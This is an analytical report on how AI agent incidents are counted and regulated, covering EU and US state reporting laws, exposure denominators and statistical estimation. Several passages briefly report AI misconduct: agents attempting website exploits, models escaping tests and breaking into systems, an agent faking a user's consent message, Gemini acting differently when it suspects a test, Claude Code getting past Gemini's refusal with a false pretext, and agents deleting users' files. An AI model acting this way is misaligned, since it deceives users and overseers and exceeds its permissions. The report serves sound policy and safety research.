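People outside the companies can fill some of these gaps. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events in October 2026 and states that the agents accessed no private data. The research group Transluce publishes traces that agents leave on public websites, including agents using models from developers who appear in few other disclosures. One post in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok that tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs, with no confirmed success. Another describes agents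 searching through historical newspapers, but neither the model nor its operator could be identified.

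## Incident reports required by law

A developer that finds a harmful action in its logs can usually decide whether to tell anyone. A reporting law removes that choice for events that meet its definition, so the data should depend less on which companies are candid. But somebody still has to notice the event, and the law only covers events above a legal threshold. It could therefore capture nearly all the known incidents of one severe kind and none of the milder ones.

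The reporting threshold also affects how companies behave. Wei and Heim describe research on US state laws that require companies to report data breaches. Where a law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches of that data even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Reported breaches could easily have risen in those states while the harm fell, because the law now covered more breaches.

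### What triggers a report

The European Union has two separate duties. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing credit and keeping electricity supplies safe. Article 55 places a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the largest models. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

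- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is about much rarer events. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

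- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

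A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will, in a single incident, materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

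New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses nearly identical definitions. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same class of models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's bill text sets the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* lists the reportable events as unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control, and incidents that indicate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

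| Duty | Trigger | Causal wording | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incident | "Directly or indirectly leads to"; a reasonable likelihood of a link is enough | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No public summary required; confidentiality rules apply |
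| EU, largest models | Serious incident | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No public summary required; confidentiality rules apply |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | "Results in", "causing" or "materially contribute", depending on the trigger | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Reports exempt from disclosure; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
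| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Reports exempt from disclosure; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | "Materially contribute" for catastrophic risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Annual report from 2029 |

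Under a reporting law, the company is the first to judge whether AI caused an incident, whereas an editor makes that judgement at the AI Incident Database. Amazon argued that misconfigured permissions, not AI, caused the Kiro outage. A company that sincerely believed such an argument might conclude that it had nothing to report. The EU's wording leaves less room for this conclusion, because a provider must report an incident even if it finds only a reasonable likelihood of an indirect link to its AI system.

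The reporting deadlines can also affect the count. California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer may amend the New York report later but does not have to, so New York's numbers could include events that turn out not to qualify. The two states might therefore report different counts for the same year, even though they share definitions.

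### Which duties apply now

Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it probably covers few systems yet. It applies to high-risk systems, and the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in July, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions.

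The European Commission's guidance, issued as a draft in September 2025, was also still unfinished when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote in the summer of 2026. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft treats misclassifications, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. Because this range is broad, whether an event must be reported will depend mostly on how serious the harm was. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined.

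The duty for the largest models has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not delay it, according to the National Law Review. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. However, providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. If they start reporting incidents involving these older models then, the total could rise without any change in the models' behaviour.

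California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. California requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its fines of up to $1 million apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers therefore have less reason to report.

### One deleted database

Suppose a coding agent built on one of the largest models wipes the live database of a ten-person firm. The firm loses $200,000 in work and sales, but nobody is hurt. Once all these laws are in effect, the results would probably be as follows.

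| Duty | Report required? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No | General coding work is not on the list of high-risk uses |
| EU, largest models | Possibly | The loss may be "serious harm to property", if the provider learns of it |
| California | No | No injury, a loss far below $1 billion, and no deception of the developer |
| New York | No | Same reasons |
| Illinois | Almost certainly no | Similar triggers and the same thresholds |

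For the EU's largest models, whether a $200,000 loss must be reported depends on a phrase whose meaning is unsettled. The loss could ruin a ten-person firm but would matter little to a bank, and the definition doesn't specify whose perspective counts. The model's provider may also never hear about the loss, particularly if another company built the agent and received the complaint.

The duty to report depends on the system's use as well as the damage. If the agent were used to rank job applicants and deleted their applications, the high-risk rules could apply from December 2027. The provider would then have to decide whether losing the applications was serious harm to property or breached the applicants' rights.

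### Why most agent incidents fall below the line

The state laws don't require a report for ordinary financial loss below $1 billion. If each lost database cost $200,000, a single incident would have to destroy more than 5,000 of them to pass that threshold. An agent could delete one small firm's database every day for a year without triggering a required report. The losses from the Replit deletion, Matt Shumer's lost files and the 30-hour outage at PocketOS were all far below the threshold.

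Some events could qualify without a catastrophe. A single bodily injury is enough to require a report if loss of control of a frontier model caused it, though SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". The deception trigger requires no harm. It might apply to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got past the limits of a hacking test. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the exception for tests may not apply. But a company could reasonably argue that exploiting a technical flaw isn't a "deceptive technique", or that the event did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The public has no right to see the reports, so outsiders may never learn how a developer answered these questions.

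An agent that lies to its user about a deletion would not meet the deception trigger, because the law refers to deception of the *developer*. The trigger therefore excludes many of the Loss of Control Observatory's cases, such as the agent that inserted a fake message from the user to simulate consent.

Even a very large loss may not qualify. The AI Incident Database includes a $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance among its agent incidents, well above the money threshold. But a cyberattack or theft counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely directed the agent, the breach may fall outside that part of the definition. The triggers therefore separate autonomous action from closely supervised misuse better than most public databases do, but only for the most extreme events.

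### What the public will see

California's first public summary of these incidents is due from 1 January 2027, and New York's from 1 January 2028. Illinois's first annual report is due on 1 January 2029, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. As of December 2026, none of the three states has had to publish a count, so reporting under these laws cannot yet show whether agent incidents are rising or falling.

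The EU could compile a fuller list than any state, because national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident they learn about. But Article 73 does not require anyone to publish that list. If the AI Office investigates a company and finds that it broke the rules, the office must publish the decision and name the company. These decisions would be a poor sample of incidents, because they would depend on which companies the office chose to investigate.

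Adding up the EU's reports would also be difficult. Providers report to the authorities of each country where an incident occurred, so one incident could produce several reports. The total would miss some harm because Article 73 requires providers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. They would normally report a patient's injury under the separate rules for medical devices.

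California's summary may contain little detail. State law requires it to include "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, but not a count by type or month. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. A total that combined the two could therefore rise because staff had more time to read the public's reports.

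The underlying reports may contain little to help an analyst explain a trend. California requires its reporting system to include only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives much the same list for Illinois. None of these items covers the agent's permissions, the user's instructions or the cause.

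Two legal changes could also make a state's counts hard to compare over time. California and New York may let developers comply through an equivalent federal reporting rule, even one that doesn't send reports to the state. A state's count could then drop suddenly because developers were reporting elsewhere. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If lawmakers raised or lowered the computing threshold in that definition, the law would cover a different set of models.

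If the first summary contains no incidents, it could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious incidents went unnoticed, or that companies judged every event to be below the reporting threshold. From 2027, California's attorney general must also publish anonymised information about reports from employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, which might help to distinguish between these explanations. If employees raised many concerns while their companies reported nothing, the lack of reported incidents would be weaker evidence that nothing serious had happened. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's law has no comparable whistleblower protections.

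### Shared fields

Different triggers would matter less if every scheme recorded the same facts, because an analyst could then apply one definition to all the reports. The OECD's common reporting framework is an attempt to standardize those facts. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as the event, the harm, who suffered it, and the system and its task. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says that the EU seeks alignment with the framework and with the OECD's incident monitor.

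A common form would make reports easier to compare, but it wouldn't capture events that the law doesn't require anyone to report. Even if California used all 29 criteria, its reports would still omit the database deletion. The answers would also come mostly from the company responsible, which may not know what the user wanted.

In the United States, the federal standards agency NIST could run a broader voluntary reporting scheme. Wei and Heim cite bills introduced in Congress in 2024 that proposed establishing or exploring voluntary reporting systems at NIST. Developers might be more willing to report to NIST because it sets standards and does not enforce regulations.

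### Who should report, and to whom

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that most systems either help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies accountable for harm. These purposes are hard to combine because a company that expects a fine has good reason to describe its mistake vaguely.

They find that mandatory reporting generally suits severe harm, where a regulator may need to act and a failure to report would be hard to justify. Voluntary reporting suits near misses, which are far more common. For agents, this could mean requiring companies to report an outage at a hospital, but letting them choose whether to report an attempted deletion that a user stopped in time. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly cover severe cases, so most lessons from ordinary agent failures will be shared only if companies choose to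 share them.

Voluntary schemes need companies to take part. US aviation's confidential scheme has worked well, partly because NASA runs it and regulators generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. But when the rail industry copied it, only 23 of 800 railroads joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily as airlines, because they compete fiercely and share little about their models.

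Who may report also affects the data. A European poll found that 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. People who lose files to an agent will probably also complain to the company that sold it to them. California, New York and Illinois let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but few people will report a deleted folder to a state emergency office, and it would not qualify as a critical safety incident anyway. China requires providers of generative AI to set up channels for users' reports, which better matches where people complain. A similar rule for agents, with a duty to pass on totals, would probably reveal more everyday failures than another government portal.

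Confidentiality has advantages. A detailed report may describe a security hole that others could exploit, and it may become evidence in a lawsuit. Employees also fear retaliation. Full anonymity makes it difficult to ask follow-up questions, so mandatory schemes for companies usually identify the reporter, at least to the authority. The three states' laws mostly follow this pattern. However, SB 53 keeps a developer's report secret from the public but does not bar the state from using it against the developer. Protection from enforcement helped aviation's scheme earn trust.

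Without public counts, nobody outside government can check what officials or companies say about the trend. Regulators aren't always neutral about their own data, and Wei and Heim point out that they may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on them. And if only an agency knows that reports of one kind of failure have tripled, businesses that rely on AI agents can't take precautions against it.

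These aims can be partly reconciled, because a trend can be drawn without the sensitive details. An agency could keep the full reports confidential and publish the number it received, the number that met the definition, and the trigger and quarter of each event. It could also separate developers' reports from those of the public. The main difficulty would be anonymity, since few companies train models above the frontier threshold and the public might easily guess which one an injury report concerned. Combining several triggers or quarters would hide the company better but make the series less detailed. That is probably acceptable for a handful of severe incidents a year, because such small numbers could not establish a trend anyway.

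## From counts to rates

Calculating an incident rate requires counting the sessions in which nothing went wrong as well as the incidents, and even a complete list of incidents would leave those sessions out. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the Loss of Control Observatory's monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. That rise alone doesn't show whether agents became more dangerous, less dangerous or neither.

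Chance is not the main doubt. If incidents happen independently of one another, each count follows a Poisson distribution, and the uncertainty in their ratio depends only on the two counts:

standard error of the log ratio = √(1/65 + 1/319) = 0.136

This gives a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 6.4. Real incidents cluster, since one faulty release can affect many users in the same week. But even if clustering tripled the variance of both counts, the interval would widen only to about 3.1 to 7.8.

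### Splitting the rise

A count can grow for three reasons, and their effects multiply:

growth in count = growth in use × growth in incident rate × growth in the share of incidents counted

Suppose people used agents three times as much in the last month as in the first, and the chance that a user posted an incident and CLTR counted it rose 1.6-fold. Those two changes would multiply the count by 4.8 with no change in the incident rate. Other combinations imply very different changes in the rate.

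| Growth in use | Share counted halves | Share unchanged | Share rises 1.6-fold | Share rises 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Rate × 4.9 | × 2.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.0 |
| 3-fold | × 3.3 | × 1.6 | × 1.0 | × 0.7 |
| 5-fold | × 2.0 | × 1.0 | × 0.6 | × 0.4 |

Mengesha and colleagues express the uncertainty in an estimate as a factor. A factor of 2 means that the 95% interval runs from half to twice the estimate. They applied such factors to their own finding that chatbots had become safer per conversation about self-harm, and found it only 58.6% likely. They put the chance that the risk had risen at 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% was unclassifiable.

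The observatory's rise is weaker evidence of a change in the incident rate. With an uncertainty of a factor of 2 in both the tripling of use and the 1.6-fold change in reporting, the rate per use could have changed by anything from a fall of almost two thirds (0.37-fold) to a 2.8-fold rise.

### How much more people use agents

Nobody appears to publish the total number of agent sessions, so estimates of exposure have to rely on data from individual products. Two useful studies are Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) also report OpenAI's user numbers for Codex, its coding agent.

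| Measure | Change | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Doubled | January to mid-February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Codex weekly users | More than tripled, to over 1.6 million | Up to early March 2026, after a new model came out | Fortune |
| Text that Codex processes per week, in tokens | Fivefold | As above | Fortune |
| Codex weekly users | More than sixfold, to over 5 million | February to early June 2026 | Axios |
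| Individual Codex users who are not developers | 137-fold | August 2025 to early June 2026 | OpenAI |
| Share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity | More than doubled | Since late 2025 | Anthropic |

These figures come from companies that benefit from looking popular, and the periods they cover don't match CLTR's. Still, a tripling of agent use between October and March looks realistic, and the true figure could well be higher. OpenClaw, for example, came out in November, so its use started from zero during the study.

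Data from the months after the study suggest how unstable reporting can be. Codex's weekly users roughly tripled between early March and early June, from 1.6 million to 5 million, while the observatory's count fell from 10.0 incidents a day to 5.3 in June, based on the monthly figure in IT之家. If Codex's growth is typical of agents in general, incidents counted per user fell by more than 80% in about three months.

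It is more likely that a smaller share of users posted about their incidents than that agents became six times safer so quickly. The excitement over OpenClaw had faded, and the new users probably differed from earlier ones. According to Eastern Eye, software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, while OpenAI's fastest-growing user groups are non-developers. If the share of incidents that get counted can fall several-fold in three months, it could easily have risen 1.6-fold in the previous five months.

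### One long session or many short ones

The number of users is a crude measure of exposure, because some people use agents far more than others. At OpenAI, the heaviest 1% of daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work per day by June 2026, using many agents in parallel. Most use is much lighter. In Claude Code, the median turn (from when the agent starts working until it stops) lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

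Because longer sessions offer more chances to fail, the choice of denominator can reverse a trend, as in this invented example.

| Invented example | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 40 |
| Tool calls | 10 million | 80 million |
| Incidents | 100 | 400 |
| Incidents per 10,000 sessions | 1 | 2 |
| Incidents per million tool calls | 10 | 5 |

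The risk per session doubles while the risk per tool call halves, and both figures are correct. Someone deciding whether to start a session needs the per-session figure, while a developer checking whether a new model makes fewer mistakes at the same work would do better with the per-call figure.

The Codex figures show a milder version of this. Dividing CLTR's 4.9-fold rise in incidents by a tripling of users gives a 60% increase per user, but using a fivefold increase in tokens instead gives no increase per token.

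Even tool calls differ in whether their effects can be undone. Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The number of irreversible calls would be a better denominator for irreversible harm than the total number of calls. If agents moved from editing code to sending emails, irreversible actions could multiply while the total stayed the same.

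Supervision also changes with experience. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. An hour of agent work with nobody watching probably carries more risk than an hour with an expert ready to step in, so adding the two together hides that difference.

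Mengesha and colleagues suggest settling these choices before counting. They write each question in a standard form: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many risk events occur in a given time? For agents, one such question might be "Among coding sessions in which the agent can delete files, in how many per month does it delete a file that the user wanted to keep?" This leaves sessions without permission to delete out of the denominator, so a sudden increase in them can't make agents look safer.

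Calculating a rate per session requires a shared definition of a session. The University of Washington's *SyFI TraceLab*, a public collection of 665,453 steps by Claude and Codex agents, defines a session as one continuous trace of work. A session often contains several user requests, each with one or more steps, or calls to the model. Anthropic can link these together in Claude Code but has no reliable way to do so when other companies build agents on its models, so even Anthropic can't calculate a rate per session for those agents.

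### Miles driven

A good denominator makes it possible to compare safety over time. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* notes that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. That comparison works because a fatal crash is almost impossible to overlook and airlines know how far their passengers fly. Measuring per mile can still mislead, because most fatal accidents happen around take-off or landing. A shift to longer flights would therefore lower the death rate per mile without making any flight safer.

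Self-driving cars provide a closer comparison, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the AI Incident Database against these reports. The database had at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, and shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for late news coverage did not produce a significant correlation either.

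This result suggests that news reports are a poor way to follow monthly risk, though the test is somewhat harsh. Many of the collisions reported to the state were presumably minor, and the database also includes some incidents from outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The database might track serious crashes better than minor ones.

Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline. They attribute the incidents to more driving rather than greater danger. They may be right, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also consistent with a constant rate per mile.

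A rate per mile is useful if companies record nearly all the miles and crashes, and if the miles are reasonably similar from year to year. Neither condition yet holds for AI agents. Developers have partial logs, no public authority collects the totals, and an agent's tasks can change much faster than a city's streets do.

### Publicity and drug safety

Drug regulators call a publicity-driven rise in reports *stimulated reporting*. A common check for it compares proportions instead of totals. Suppose liver damage appears in 10% of the reports about one drug (20 of 200) and in 2% of the reports about other drugs. The ratio of the two percentages is five, and it stays at five if publicity doubles every kind of report about the drug.

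The check fails when the publicity is specifically about liver damage. If only liver damage reports double, they make up 40 of 220 reports, and the ratio rises to about nine even though the drug is no more harmful than before.

CLTR's comparison of incidents with related posts has the same weakness. General excitement about AI would raise both counts, so it can't explain why incidents grew faster than posts. But much of the publicity has been about the behaviour CLTR counts. In July 2026, when the observatory's monthly total nearly doubled, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models made news by escaping from tests and breaking into companies' systems, as Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes. Users who read those stories may have checked their own agents' logs more suspiciously.

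One test would be to separate harms that users can hardly miss, such as a deleted production database, from behaviour they notice only if they look for it, such as a faked message of consent. Publicity should increase reports of the second kind much more than reports of the first. If both rise together, greater use or greater risk becomes a better explanation. CLTR already has the posts needed to try this.

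### Two lists of the same events

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many events nobody recorded. Biologists developed it to count animals: they catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked. Epidemiologists use the same idea to estimate the number of disease cases, as in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025).

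For incidents, the two catches would be two lists:

estimated total = incidents on list A × incidents on list B ÷ incidents on both

Suppose list A has 60 agent incidents, list B has 50, and 15 appear on both. List B then includes a quarter of the incidents on list A. If it also includes a quarter of all incidents, the total is 200. The two lists contain 95 different incidents between them, so 105 would be on neither list.

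This works only if being on one list does not change an incident's chance of being on the other, and if the analyst matches the lists correctly. In the table, the true total is always 200.

| Invented example | List A | List B | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists, matched correctly | 60 | 50 | 15 | 200 |
| List B copies another 15 incidents from list A | 60 | 65 | 30 | 130 |
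| The analyst misses 5 of the 15 matches | 60 | 50 | 10 | 300 |

Entries constantly pass between public lists of AI incidents. Journalists find stories on X, news-based databases collect the journalists' articles, and people on X then post about the articles. The OECD's monitor even recorded the observatory's July total as an incident. This copying increases the overlap between lists, and so does fame. An event like the deletion of Summer Yue's emails is likely to reach every list, while a small firm's lost spreadsheet may reach none. Because the overlap is too large, the estimate of total incidents based on it is too low.

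Matching errors bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Many posts give neither the user's name nor the date, and one database may record a single incident where another records three. With errors in both directions, an estimate from today's lists could be wrong by a large factor, with no way to tell whether it is too high or too low.

A random sample would solve the problem of independence. If a developer had auditors read randomly chosen sessions, an incident's fame could not affect its chance of selection. Analysts could then estimate the total by dividing the public count by the share of the auditors' incidents that users had also reported, although the estimate would be very rough if only a few matched.

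### Disease surveillance

Public health agencies also work with counts that miss most cases. *A Bayesian Spatiotemporal Model to Estimate Disease Burden Using Hospital-Based Active Surveillance* (2026) combines routine reports with active surveillance, in which staff search for cases. It estimates that the routine system caught 25% to 34% of cases and the active system caught 14%, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%.

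A known capture rate is useful even when it is low. If a system catches 14% of cases and has recorded 14, the total is about 100, or between 54 and 200 given that range. AI incident databases have no such estimate. The hospital study estimates cases only among people who come to hospital, not among everyone who is ill. Developers' logs would have a similar limit, because they would only include incidents in the use that a developer monitors.

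Reporting delays are easier to correct. *Nowcasting* means estimating how many events have already happened but have not yet been reported. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) describes this problem in economics, insurance and epidemiology. If a database usually receives 40% of a month's incidents by the end of that month, and it has 20 at the end of this month, the eventual total should be about 50.

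Nowcasting depends on reporting delays staying roughly the same. In the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents, but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. Delays for agent incidents can be short or long. A user may post about a deleted folder within the hour, while Anthropic took about seven months to find a break-in by one of its models. Nowcasting also can't correct for incidents that are never reported.

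Abraham and colleagues applied a complete set of such corrections to the AI Incident Database, adjusting for delays, exposure and media attention. Software then assigned each month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". For self-driving cars, the phases from the database matched those from California's collision reports in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

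They therefore propose that panels of experts decide the phase, using the data as one input. Their demonstration identifies real changes, such as the arrival and departure of the company Cruise in California. But it assumes that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents mainly depends on the miles driven. We can't make the same assumption about agents, because whether new models are more dangerous is the question at issue. GPT-5.6 deleted users' home directories soon after its release, so a new model can bring new dangers.

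Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage as a measure of exposure, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of GitHub stars for eight deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less. Stars show interest in a tool but not how often anyone uses it, and the researchers accept that the phases in their study describe reporting relative to the availability of tools. Stars for OpenClaw would be an equally weak measure of its use.

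### Asking the same people again

A fixed panel could avoid several of these problems. A researcher would recruit a representative group of users or companies and ask them every month how much they used agents and what went wrong. The answers would provide data on both incidents and exposure, and publicity would matter less because the researcher would ask everyone, including those with no incident to report. Mengesha and colleagues recommend such surveys, along with data from providers, for harms that are too common, diffuse or private for incident reports to capture.

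No such panel seems to exist for agents, and it would have to be large. If 2,000 people each ran ten sessions a week, with one incident per 10,000 sessions, they would have about 26 incidents in three months. That would be enough to detect a doubling of the rate, but a 30% increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Panel members would also have to notice incidents, and being asked every month might make them more watchful. Some would drop out, perhaps because an agent had destroyed their work. A panel recruited in 2025 would contain too many programmers by 2026, so researchers would have to add new members and report the original group separately. These problems are familiar in survey research and seem more manageable than guessing how many people post on X.

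### What the existing series support

There is strong evidence that recorded incidents have increased over the past few years. The AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the observatory all recorded more incidents in their latest months than when their series began. The increase has not been steady, though, and the observatory's count fell in June 2026.

**Actual incidents** involving agents have very probably increased, but the best evidence for this comes from how much people use them. If people use agents several times as much, incidents must increase unless the incident rate falls by at least the same factor. Anthropic's newest models improved by more than that in one sandbox test, but it would be surprising if every common kind of failure had become rare that quickly. The size of the increase is unknown.

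The public series do not show whether risk per use has risen or fallen. Over CLTR's five months, it could have fallen sharply or nearly tripled, depending on which reasonable assumptions are made about use and reporting. Comparing only the first and last months would also hide any reversal in between, a limitation Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

The series also don't establish that incidents are becoming more severe. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe most of the harm in their data as limited, mild or easy to recover from, with a few moderately severe exceptions, but a single five-month collection is too short to show a trend. The news-based databases include larger losses, such as the theft from Binance, but journalists are more likely to report large losses. Agents now have access to more valuable things, which is a good reason to expect greater harm but not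 a measurement of it.

### Whether to act on imperfect counts

Some decisions don't need a rate, because one well-documented case is enough to prove that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several such cases. In one, Google's Gemini apparently mistook a real conversation for a test and adjusted its answers. In another, Gemini refused Claude Code's request to transcribe a video, and Claude Code got the transcript by pretending it was for people with hearing impairments. If the session transcripts are authentic, developers have something to investigate even if such behaviour occurs only once in ten million sessions.

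Counts can also give early warning. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6's deletions after a handful of similar reports, and more people would have lost files if it had waited for a reliable rate. A plausible increase in risk is enough reason to take easy precautions, such as keeping an agent in a sandbox or making backups that it can't reach.

Expensive decisions need better evidence, partly because news coverage can raise incident counts, which then prompt more coverage. Abraham and colleagues give an example from the AI Incident Database's own blog, which described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a story with "study finds" in the headline. Articles like this can enter the OECD's monitor as new incidents and encourage users to report more cases, which gives journalists another rise to write about. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth,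 2026), Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, says that increased media scrutiny accounts for part of the growth in reported incidents.

Acting on raw counts can also punish the companies that disclose most. More than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involved an unknown developer, according to Booth, so blame falls on the developers whose names are known. If a government restricted the company with the most recorded incidents, the easiest way for that company to lower its count would be to publish less, and everyone would then know less about the danger.

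A rising count is a good reason to investigate and take easy precautions, but ranking companies or declaring that agents have become riskier should require a rate. Companies act without rates when the incidents are serious enough. Parekh (2026) reports in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* that by late September 2026, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July.

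### A minimum dataset

A credible claim about agent risk would need five things.

| Element | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Frozen definition | One written rule for what counts as harm, whose wishes matter and where one incident ends and the next begins |
| Logged exposure | Monthly sessions, tool calls and hours of agent work, separated by product, permissions and level of human approval |
| Random audits | Trained reviewers read sessions chosen by lottery, including sessions that no user or monitor flagged |
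| Severity coding | A fixed scale for the loss and the effort needed to repair it, with "unknown" as an option |
| Dated method changes | A public log of changes to search terms, tags, models and thresholds, with the old and new methods both applied to the same months |

Random audits are the hardest part because incidents are rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 sessions in a month. Its monitor flags 2,000, and reviewers confirm 60 as incidents. Auditors then read 10,000 of the unflagged sessions and find one more incident. That suggests the monitor missed about 100, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 560. If the auditors had found none, the monitor could still have missed as many as about 300.

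Auditors can get a much more precise estimate by sampling mostly from sessions in which serious harm was possible. Suppose agents deleted files or spent money in 50,000 of the unflagged sessions, and all 100 missed incidents were among them. A random sample of 10,000 of those sessions would contain about 20 incidents, which narrows the estimate of missed incidents to roughly 60 to 150. The auditors would still need a smaller sample of the remaining sessions, in case an agent had caused harm in a way nobody had thought of.

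A log doesn't always show what the user wanted, so auditors would have to ask some users whether they had wanted to keep a deleted file. This raises privacy problems, and some business customers would refuse to take part. The developer should publish the share of sessions that auditors could not examine, because a low incident rate means little if the most sensitive work is missing from the sample.

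Some of the other elements would take very little work. Atherton and McGregor already date each version of their guide, and tell anyone who audits the database from a saved copy to record the copy's date. Other projects could do the same now. When a definition has to change, projects can keep the series usable by applying both the old and new definitions for a period. If the old definition yields 100 incidents in a quarter and the new one yields 140, analysts can divide later counts by 1.4 to compare them with the old ones, at least until the mix of incidents changes.

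Exposure logs and audits depend on the developers, and each has little reason to publish them unless the others do too. A regulator could ask all of them at once. The EU already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and its code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar provision for the largest. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how to analyse the data. The European Commission could fill that gap by asking each company for the same few monthly totals, in the same units, and having an outside auditor check them.
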